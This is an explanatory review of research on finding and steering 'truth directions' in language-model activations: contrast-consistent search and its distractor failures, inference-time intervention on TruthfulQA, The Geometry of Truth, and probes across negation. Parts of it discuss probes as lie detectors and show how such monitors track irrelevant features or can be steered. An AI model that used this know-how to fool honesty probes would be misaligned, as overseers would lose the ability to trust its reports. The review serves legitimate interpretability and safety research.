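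"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS with six models on ten datasets, including reviews, news topics and questions about a passage. It compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question directly and takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. A calibrated version moves the threshold so that the model gives each answer half the time.

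| Method | Mean accuracy | Spread across prompts (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot prompting | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

These averages exclude T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Compared with calibrated prompting, CCS's accuracy ranged from 12.7 percentage points higher in T5 to 2.2 points lower in RoBERTa.

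To test whether CCS could find the right answer when the model's output was wrong, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. In UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with extra training on question answering, the accuracy of calibrated prompting fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prefix didn't affect most of the other models, so they couldn't be used to test whether CCS helps. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop, rather than the false content.

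The logical rule also contributed little to the accuracy. Burns and colleagues got 70.1 per cent, only 1.1 points below CCS, when they instead used the first principal component of the differences between the two activations in each pair as the direction.

### How many directions satisfy the rule

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested untrained probes with random weights. Their accuracy averaged about 75 per cent on some of the easier datasets. Guessing gives 50 per cent, but each probe's sign is chosen afterwards to give the higher score, so a probe that is right 25 per cent of the time scores 75 per cent. A random probe is therefore a fairer baseline than guessing. One of the CCS researchers replied that an improvement from 75 to 95 per cent would still remove four-fifths of the errors.

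Roger then ran CCS 20 times, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 runs. In UnifiedQA, for instance, removing the first direction reduced accuracy from 92 to 91 per cent. But when he removed the difference in means between true and false texts, the accuracy of both CCS and a probe trained with labels fell to about 50 per cent. So that single direction contained all the information a linear probe could use, and CCS found only directions that partly overlap with it. The CCS researcher answered that the paper had not claimed to find a unique direction, and that the more interesting question was whether the 20 directions sort statements the same way.

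The probes often broke the logical rule on new questions too, rating both texts in a pair as true or both as false. The CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss on test data than a probe that ignores its input and always answers 0.4, which has a loss of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2. The final answer could still be right because it depends only on which of the two probabilities is higher.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana". If the probe gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for questions with "banana", and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 for all others, its loss is zero on every pair, yet it answers yes to exactly the questions that contain "banana".

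The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can implement them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research therefore ran experiments on three models, including the company's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They took film reviews from IMDB and appended "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The accuracy of CCS, PCA and K-means at classifying the reviews fell to 50 per cent. PCA and K-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

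The normalisation step does not prevent this. It removes the average effect of the answer ("positive" or "negative"), but it leaves a direction that tracks the combination of answer and added word, because the average along that direction is the same for both answers. The direction that tracks the truth also depends on a combination, in this case of the answer and the content of the review.

A more realistic test added a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The prompt also included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when the prompt stated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the direction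 may not represent Alice's belief, since a feature that detects whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match would give the same results.

The third experiment left Alice's opinion implicit. In a topic classification task, the examples showed her answering correctly except about companies, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, while PCA and K-means mostly stayed accurate.

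Burns and Farquhar and colleagues disagree about how many features behave like truth. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns (2022) argued for unsupervised methods partly in the hope that there would be only a few such features, so that researchers could check each one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs would be as consistent under negation as the truth. Nobody has counted these features, but the experiments show that an unsupervised method can find at least some of them instead of the intended one.

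### Later tests of contrast-consistent search

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed a partial remedy in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They group similar activations into clusters and normalise each cluster separately. If one cluster contains only the "banana" prompts, the added word does not vary within it, so subtracting the averages also removes the combination of word and answer. This reduced the distraction, but it depends on the clusters matching the distracting feature. They also found that standard CCS was less easily distracted than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

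Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined why CCS works when it does. The accuracy of CCS at the answer token in Llama-2-7B ranged from 100 per cent on simple comparisons to 54 per cent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On five datasets where CCS worked well, probes trained with only the confidence term of the loss reached 81 to 100 per cent, while those trained with only the consistency term reached 60 to 70 per cent.

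The consistency term fails alone because a probe can satisfy it with a direction along which the activations hardly vary, which puts every probability near 0.5. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with large variation, and in well-made contrast pairs the direction with the largest variation tends to be the intended one. This fits the finding that CCS and PCA give similar results, and it explains why the probe can pick up a prominent but irrelevant feature instead. Schouten and Bloem's version finds a direction along which the sum of the two activations in a pair is small relative to how much the activations vary. It has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on random starting weights, and its accuracy is about the same as that of CCS.

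Newer unsupervised methods are more accurate than CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced one that searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. It scored 77.0 per cent on grade-school maths solutions and 90.9 per cent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. CCS scored 67.0 and 63.0 per cent, even with its best layer chosen afterwards.

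But a higher score on a clean dataset does not resolve the objection from Farquhar and colleagues. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. When the task was to judge whether claims such as politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched a claim's political leaning better than its accuracy. On maths problems, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions.

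CCS did much worse when trained only on correct maths solutions, which is a problem in practice because someone looking for rare errors would have mostly correct examples. Surprisingly, training only on incorrect solutions did no harm. A second practical problem is that none of the methods gave much less confident answers on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, than on maths. Probes trained with labels on an easier task did not reliably solve these problems, so the lack of labels is only part of the difficulty.

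Researchers have applied CCS to model outputs as well as inputs. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements in generated text, includes CCS as a way to flag wrong answers. *OpenHalDet* trains the probe without labels but uses labels to decide which end of the direction means "wrong".

### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues wanted to change a model's answers, so they had to intervene while it generated text. Their method, inference-time intervention (ITI), acts on individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit answers based on popular misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave them 5,918 labeled question-answer pairs.

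They ran LLaMA-7B on each pair and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head they fitted a logistic regression probe on four-fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, for a head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3 per cent. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024 in the model.

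For each selected head, they computed the difference in means between true and false answers. With u for this vector divided by its length, and σ for the standard deviation of the head's activations along u, the intervention replaces the head's output x with

x′ = x + α·σ·u

Inference-time intervention applies the shift at every token that the model generates. It uses α = 15, so each selected head's output moves 15 standard deviations towards "true", far beyond its normal variation along that direction. The added vector is the same for every question, so one can also build it permanently into the model's weights.

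TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score without answering anything. The main measure is therefore the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA that other groups had trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
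| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| LLaMA-7B + ITI | 42.3% | 45.1% | 28.8% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% | 27.8% |
| Alpaca + ITI | 65.1% | 66.6% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Vicuna + ITI | 74.0% | 88.6% | 38.9% |

The drop in informative answers is clearest in Vicuna, where their share fell from about 93 to 84 per cent, calculated by dividing the combined score by the truthfulness score. In LLaMA-7B, the combined score first rose and then fell as Li and colleagues strengthened the intervention, because the model answered "I have no comment" more often.

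ITI doubled Alpaca's score for written answers but raised its multiple-choice score by only 4.1 points. In the multiple-choice test, the model doesn't write anything, and a question counts as correct if the model gives a true answer the highest probability. Much of the improvement in written answers may therefore come from a change in how the model answers, for instance more cautiously, and less from a better ability to tell true claims from false ones.

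Li and colleagues also compared several directions in LLaMA-7B, each at its best strength. From a baseline of 30.5 per cent, a random direction gave 31.2, a CCS direction 33.4, the probe's own weights 34.8, and the difference in means 42.3. The probe's weights are the best direction for telling true answers from false ones on the training data, but not for changing the model's behaviour. Schouten and Bloem explain this geometrically. If another property correlates with truth in the activations, the direction that best separates the two classes differs from the direction that leads from one to the other. The next section covers a more careful causal comparison.

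In a separate comparison using 5 per cent of the questions, ITI reached 43.5 per cent, while prompting with example questions and answers reached 49.5 per cent. Combining the two gave 51.4 per cent.

Li and colleagues tested whether the directions work outside TruthfulQA by applying them unchanged to three other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions (queries people had typed into Google), from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA, and from 35.7 to 40.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In all three tests, the model chose between given answers, so the results do not show whether its written answers on other topics would improve.

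### Whether the model had the right answer all along

Li and colleagues report a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of their probes and the accuracy of LLaMA-7B's answers. They suggest that the model represents how likely a claim is to be true even when it writes something false. However, the two accuracies come from different tasks. A probe classifies a given answer as true or false, so guessing would score 50 per cent, while the model has to write its own answer to a question designed to elicit false ones. The probes were also trained on TruthfulQA's labels, which the model was not trained on.

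Even on the same task, a probe that is more accurate than a model's outputs does not necessarily reveal hidden knowledge. The talk *Cognitive Dissonance* describes a typical result in which the outputs are 70 per cent accurate and the probe is 75 per cent accurate. The probe might be right and the output wrong in 15 per cent of cases, with the reverse in 10 per cent. The 5-point gap would then look more like two imperfect classifiers making different mistakes than like hidden knowledge in 5 per cent of cases.

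### Later tests of inference-time intervention

ITI has remained a standard baseline. It intervenes in the same way on every question, and newer methods mostly change that. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) notes that steering with a fixed strength can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Its method adjusts the strength based on the answer generated so far and doesn't steer correct answers, and it scored far higher than ITI on TruthfulQA. *IDEEA* (2026) still ranks heads by probe accuracy but replaces the single direction with one that depends on the input.

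ITI does not transfer reliably to newer models. In *REAL* (2025), it raised multiple-choice accuracy by 2 to 6 points in three Llama models and lowered it slightly in two others. In two Qwen2.5 models, it reduced accuracy from about 40 per cent to 31 and 24 per cent. The paper proposes a competing method, and an intervention strength better suited to Qwen might have reduced accuracy less.

The scores also depend on the judge, so scores from different judges are not comparable. Li and colleagues used fine-tuned GPT-3 models to rate the answers. With GPT-5.1 as judge, *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports 57.6 per cent truthfulness and only 27.8 per cent informativeness for ITI in LLaMA2-7B-Chat. It describes both as modest gains over the unsteered model, so the low informativeness comes largely from the model or the judge. However, *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering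 via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that several competitive steering methods reduce informativeness, while its own method kept it above 96 per cent in Llama-3-8B.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares a general truth direction, shared by several kinds of true and false text, with directions specific to one kind in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Steering along most of the specific directions made the model better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to factual questions, while steering along the general one made it worse. The effect was larger when the model was already more confident, which suggests that the intervention mainly strengthens correct answers the model already favours. A direction that works well for monitoring many kinds of statement may therefore work poorly for correcting a model's answers.

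## The Geometry of Truth experiments

A direction that separates true from false text in one dataset may track a feature that only correlates with truth there, as the "banana" experiments on contrast-consistent search showed. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose their datasets to rule out as many such features as they could. They studied the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, looking for a single direction that separates true from false statements on unrelated subjects. Shifting activations along that direction should also change whether the model labels a statement true or false.

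### Simple statements and unlikely text

Marks and Tegmark chose easy statements so that a probe would be unlikely to fail because the model hadn't learned the facts. Each main dataset has one subject and one sentence template. For the false statements about cities, they sampled each wrong country as often as it occurs in the true statements, so a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Other datasets join two statements about cities with "and" or "or", and three from earlier work contain messier claims about companies and general knowledge.

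Probability is the most obvious property that could be confused with truth, because a model trained to predict text gives most true statements a higher probability than false ones. Negation reverses this pattern. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. A direction that tracked probability would therefore misjudge most negated statements. As a further control, Marks and Tegmark used an earlier LLaMA model to generate 10,000 texts with no factual content. Each text ends with either the model's most likely token or its 100th most likely. A direction found from these texts should track probability rather than truth.

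Another possible substitute is the wording of the statements. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on the statements' words and letter sequences, without any language model. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on unseen statements and the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that the 70B model assigns to it.

| Dataset | Example | Correlation of truth with probability | Accuracy from wording alone |
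|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. (false) | 0.85 | 46% |
| Negated cities | The city of Baghdad is not in China. (true) | −0.63 | 45% |
| Spanish words | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". (false) | 0.95 | 65% |
| Negated Spanish words | The Spanish word "silla" does not mean "neighbor". (true) | −0.89 | 49% |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. (false) | not reported | 99% |
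| Smaller than | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. (true) | not reported | 97% |

The comparisons are easy to classify without working out which number is larger. All of them use numbers between 51 and 99, so a statement that begins "ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true, and a classifier can learn a weight for each number word in each position. A probe that classifies unseen comparisons correctly is therefore poor evidence of a truth direction unless it also works on a different dataset.

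### Locating the activations

Marks and Tegmark began by using activation patching to find which activations affect the model's answer. Their prompt gave two statements, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the last statement true. They patched activations from the Toronto version into the Chicago version, one token and one layer at a time. After each patch, they measured the model's log probability for "TRUE" minus its log probability for "FALSE".

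In the 13B model, three groups of activations had a large effect. The first was at the name of the city, where the two prompts differ. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the activations already encode the answer. Converting them directly into logits gives the highest scores to tokens such as "true" and "TRUE". The third was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the third group encodes whether the whole statement is true, and used it in the rest of their experiments. Tigges and colleagues had found sentiment stored at punctuation in the same way. In the 70B model, the pattern appeared for cities but not for Spanish words.

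### Plots of true and false statements

Next, Marks and Tegmark ran the models on single statements, without examples or a question, and recorded the activation at the full stop. They subtracted each dataset's average activation and plotted the results along the first two principal components. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements visibly separated in the datasets with a fixed template. Fixed templates help here, as they did with the toy film reviews, because little besides truth varies between the statements.

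The axis that separated true from false statements about cities also separated them in several other datasets, with clear exceptions. In layer 12 of the 13B model, the axes for statements about cities and for their negations were nearly perpendicular. True and false "larger than" statements separated in the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements in the 13B model, but in the same direction in the 70B model. In the 7B model, these comparisons clustered by superficial features such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

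Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features. One, t, goes with truth in both datasets. The other, a, goes with truth in one and with falsehood in the other. For cities, a might be close association: Beijing and China are closely associated, which makes "Beijing is in China" true and "Beijing is not in China" false. The difference in means is then t + a for cities and t − a for negated cities. If t and a are perpendicular, the cosine similarity of the two differences is

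(|t|² − |a|²) / (|t|² + |a|²)

where |t| and |a| are the lengths of t and a. The cosine is −0.8 if a is three times as long as t, 0 if they are equally long, and 0.8 if t is three times as long. In the 13B model, the axes for cities and negated cities went through this whole sequence from the early to the later layers, from opposite to perpendicular to aligned. This is what one would expect if the model first computes association and then something closer to truth, although Marks and Tegmark did not isolate an association feature. The formula also gives a reason to combine a dataset with its negations when looking for a truth direction, since averaging t + a and t − a leaves only t.

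### Why logistic regression can miss a feature's direction

Even without a feature like a, logistic regression can give a direction that differs from the one along which truth changes the activations. Suppose that activations have two numbers and that the true average minus the false average is δ = (2, 0). Truth therefore affects only the first number. Suppose also that another property, such as the subject of the sentence, is unrelated to truth and moves activations back and forth along (1, 1). The scatter of the activations around their class averages might then have the covariance matrix

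Σ = [5 4; 4 5]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The 5s are the variances of the two numbers, and the 4s indicate that the numbers tend to rise and fall together. If both classes are normally distributed with this covariance, the best linear classifier has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹δ = (10/9, −8/9)

which point about 39 degrees away from δ. The second number has a negative weight although it contains no information about truth. It indicates how much the unrelated property has raised or lowered the first number, so subtracting part of it removes some of the noise. Accuracy rises from about 67 per cent with δ as the weights to 77 per cent with w.

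Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this direction given unlimited data of this kind. They therefore use the difference in means, which they call the mass-mean direction. They apply the correction Σ⁻¹ only when they test a probe on the dataset it came from, because the scatter may differ in other datasets.

They also cite a theorem that explains Roger's finding about the difference in means. When two classes have the same average activation, no linear probe fitted to those data can predict the class better than a constant guess. Removing the difference in means makes the averages equal.

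### Transfer between datasets

In the transfer experiments, Marks and Tegmark found a direction in one dataset, or in a dataset and its opposite, and tested it on the others. The difference in means was about as accurate on average as logistic regression and contrast-consistent search in the two larger models, but less accurate than both in the 7B model. Garg compared some of the published difference-in-means results with those of classifiers trained on the wording of the same statements.

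| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than + smaller than | Spanish words | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities + negated cities | Negated Spanish words | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows are the best evidence in the paper for a general truth direction. Statements comparing numbers have almost nothing in common with statements about Spanish vocabulary except that both can be true or false, yet a direction found on one classifies the other almost perfectly. The second row is also evidence against probability as the explanation, because true statements in that test set are mostly less probable than false ones. Directions found on the likely and unlikely texts did well on Spanish words but worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability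 are negatively correlated.

Directions from a single dataset were much less reliable. In the 13B model, the direction from "larger than" misclassified almost every "smaller than" statement, as the plots would suggest. In the 70B model, it was barely better than guessing, although the plot had shown true and false statements separating along a common axis in both datasets. Both can be true if the difference in means for "larger than" combines that common axis with something specific to the dataset.

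Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models represent truth more abstractly. This fits their averages over all test sets, but not their results for every pair of datasets. When probes trained on the cities dataset were tested on its negated version, accuracy fell from 75 per cent in the 13B model to 37 per cent in the 70B model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) later gave the claim some support, reporting that the truth direction for affirmative statements and a more general one are more consistent in more capable models.

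### Changing the model's verdict

The interventions tested whether the model uses these directions. The prompt contained two labelled statements about Spanish words and a third for the model to judge, again followed by "This statement is:". Marks and Tegmark added a vector to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted the vector if it was true. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average activations for false statements would give the same output from its probe as the average activations for true statements. For the difference in means, the scaled vector is the difference itself.

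They measured the outcome with the normalised indirect effect (NIE). Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. With D_false and D_true for the averages without intervention, and D* for the average over false statements with the vector added,

NIE = (D* − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

If D is −0.4 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the intervention raises D for false statements to 0.45, the NIE is 0.85. An NIE of 0 means the intervention has no effect. At 1, the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, and above 1 it does so more confidently. The formula for making true statements look false swaps the two classes.

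| Direction from | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities + negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities + negated cities | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
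| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than + smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger than + smaller than | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

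A vector computed from statements about cities makes the 13B model accept wrong translations of Spanish words, with 77 per cent of the effect of actually changing a statement from false to true. The logistic regression vector from the same statements has only 13 per cent of that effect. The two probes classify the Spanish statements with very similar accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have predicted this gap.

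In the 70B model the gap is much smaller, and logistic regression has a larger effect than the difference in means on true statements when the direction comes from the cities dataset, with or without its negated statements. If we average the effects of the two kinds of intervention, the difference in means beats both logistic regression and contrast-consistent search in seven of the eight combinations of model and truth dataset, though the evidence for it comes mainly from the 13B model.

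The scaling may also explain part of the gap. In the two-dimensional example, the difference in means adds (2, 0). The vector along w that changes the probe's score by the same amount is about (1.22, −0.98), which is shorter and moves the activation only 61 per cent as far in the direction in which truth changes it. In general, this share is the squared cosine of the angle between w and the difference in means, so at 70 degrees it would be 12 per cent. Logistic regression may therefore have done badly in the 13B model partly because its vectors were too short, and the published comparison does not separate this effect from the quality of the direction.

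Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) reproduced one of the main results with *MURANO*, a software toolkit for such experiments. They recomputed the difference in means for cities and their negations in the 13B model, then added or subtracted it in layers 8 to 14, at the two tokens around the final full stop. Their NIEs were 0.88 and 0.98, compared with the original 0.85 and 0.97, but their probe accuracies differed from the published ones by up to 10.5 percentage points.

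### The effect of a direction from likely text

The table contains no random direction, so the closest thing to a control is the direction derived from likely and unlikely text. Its effect is large for a control. In the 13B model, it moved false statements 70 per cent of the way to true, almost as far as the direction derived from "larger than" did. In the 70B model, it moved them further than three of the four truth directions did.

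Marks and Tegmark suggest that the correlation between truth and probability may explain this. The correlation is 0.95 for the statements about Spanish words, the only ones used in the interventions. The two labelled examples in the prompt come from the same dataset, so a model could often give the right labels by judging only whether a translation is probable. If it did, making a false statement look probable would make it answer "TRUE", even if nothing had changed along a truth direction.

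However, the correlation cannot be the whole explanation. It is the same whichever method produced the direction, but logistic regression on the same likely and unlikely texts gave an NIE of only 0.05 in the 13B model. Also, every difference-in-means direction from true and false statements had a larger effect on true statements than on false ones, while the one from likely text had a larger effect on false statements, most clearly in the 70B model (0.68, against 0.27 on true statements). If it were just a weaker version of the truth direction, one would expect both effects to be smaller but the effect on true statements to still be the larger of the two. Part of its effect may be a general push towards answering "TRUE".

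Repeating the intervention on negated statements about Spanish words would be a better test. Truth and probability have a correlation of −0.89 there, so adding a probability direction should push the model towards the wrong verdict, while adding a truth direction should still make false statements look true. Without this test, the probes, which worked on negated statements, provide much stronger evidence against the probability explanation than the interventions do.

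### The effect of adding opposite comparisons

Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" training data made the probe more accurate on statements about Spanish words, but in the 13B model it reduced the NIE of the difference in means from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark found this result puzzling. Adding negated statements to the cities training data had raised the NIE from 0.77 to 0.85.

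The two comparison datasets are the same size, so their combined difference in means, t, is the average of the two separate ones. The vector for "larger than" is then t + s and the one for "smaller than" is t − s, where s is half the difference between the two. Using both datasets instead of "larger than" alone removes s and leaves t unchanged. So a large part of the original effect on Spanish words depended on s, a component that is associated with truth in one set of comparisons and with falsehood in the other. This component can hardly be truth itself, although nobody has identified what it is. In the 70B model, removing s made almost no difference (0.67 and 0.66), so the effect there seems to come from what the two datasets share.

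This weakens the argument from interventions in the 13B model. A vector can strongly affect the verdict because it contains something other than truth that the model also uses to answer. The direction from cities and their negations is the most convincing of those tested, because combining the datasets removes any component that has opposite signs in the two, and the effect still grew.

### Limits of the evidence

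"The Geometry of Truth" uses simple, uncontroversial statements to keep the experiment clean, but nearly all the true ones are also widely believed. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they therefore cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". They defined truth narrowly, as the factual accuracy of a statement, which excludes both correct answers to questions and deception. They also tested only one family of models, so the apparent effect of scale rests on three models.

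The *Geometry of Truth* datasets contain no statements that a model has no basis for judging. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added such statements by inventing names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A probe with one direction and one threshold must classify this statement as true or false. They tested 16 open models and found that the internal signal for statements that are neither true nor false differs from the signals for true and false ones, and that common probes did not give a reliable direction that transferred between datasets. They also object that training labels reflect what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned.

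### Why a model might learn a truth direction

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose an explanation for why training a model to predict text should produce a truth direction. They suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

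They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1 per cent of the events with a definite label were marked as not having happened. Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as they would if the labels were independent. This is only indirect support, because a news article can truthfully report that something did not happen.

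Their main evidence comes from a model small enough to analyse completely. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. After reading "France Rome Japan", a model that has noticed the mismatch can stop expecting "Tokyo". When there are many possible attributes, knowing whether the text is a true one improves the prediction of the last token by an average of

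H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

The entropy of a text's truth label is 1 bit if half the texts are true, 0.72 bits if 80 per cent are, and 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are. Representing truth can therefore help the model predict text at least slightly, even when falsehoods are rare.

The model has one layer, in which attention averages information from the tokens so far. It also has a normalisation step, a standard component of language models that rescales each activation to a fixed length. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, after training, the attention part does roughly the following with the first two tokens. For "France", it subtracts the vector for France and adds the vector that raises the logit for "Paris". For an attribute it does the reverse, so for "Paris" it adds the vector for France and subtracts the one that raises the logit for "Paris". In a true pair everything cancels.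 With "France Rome", four unrelated vectors remain:

−France + (logit for Paris) + Italy − (logit for Rome)

Suppose all these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Averaging over two tokens halves each of the four, giving them a combined length of 1. The activation at the second token also contains that token's own vector and a vector that marks its position, each of length 1. Its length is therefore √2 after a true pair and √3 after a false one. Before normalisation, the position along the marker is 1 in both cases, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate true from false pairs in general. After normalisation to length 1, the position along the marker is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones, so the marker is now a truth direction.

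Normalisation also affects the next prediction. When the first pair matches, the activation at "Japan" is shorter before normalisation, so normalisation enlarges the part that raises the logit for "Tokyo" and the model assigns "Tokyo" a higher probability. When the first pair doesn't match, "Tokyo" has no lead over the next most likely attribute. In this model, a statement counts as true if its attribute matches the one the model has memorised for that subject.

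Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a version that also learned its token vectors and attention, on 512 subjects with 99 per cent true texts. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could not separate true from false texts until about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability after a false pair. With 99.9 per cent true texts, the separation took longer to appear, and with only true texts it never appeared. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences also memorised the facts before they separated true from false texts.

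Results from full-sized models support the hypothesis more than the mechanism. In Llama-3-8B, the correct completion of a sentence was about 4.5 times less probable when the prompt began with two false sentences than when it began with two true ones. Adding three times the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to make the correct completion more probable, even after false sentences. This is consistent with the idea that the model uses such a direction to control how much it relies on what it has memorised.

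Checkpoints from the training of Pythia-6.9B show that memorisation and separation overlapped instead of following one another. The AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true rose from 0.59 at step 3,000 to 0.75 at step 20,000 and 0.83 at the end, while the share of facts the model completed correctly rose from 24 to 66 and then 88 per cent. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in this model, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. They present their toy model as one way a truth direction can arise, and expect larger models to have others.

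## Whether one truth direction covers negation, other subjects and harder tasks

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth and changes little else, so it is an obvious test for a truth probe. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to separate true from false statements using a model's activations. The network also worked on subjects outside its training data, but all of its training statements were affirmative. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into such statements and found that the network failed. Its accuracy dropped by roughly 20 per cent, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) by Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the network had learned a feature that correlates with truth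 in the training data but not beyond it.

The failure could mean that the model has no general representation of truth, or that training on affirmative statements alone misses it. Marks and Tegmark's results supported the second explanation, because directions found by training on a dataset together with its negations worked on other subjects. But the results did not show whether the model has one general truth direction or separate ones for affirmative and negated statements.

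### A general direction and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, collected statements on six subjects, including cities, chemical elements and inventors, each in an affirmative and a negated version. They recorded activations at the last token in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B and approximated each one by

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P are the vectors that give the closest approximation over all statements. They correspond to the features t and a that Marks and Tegmark had proposed to explain their plots, so only the sign of the t_P term depends on whether the statement is negated.

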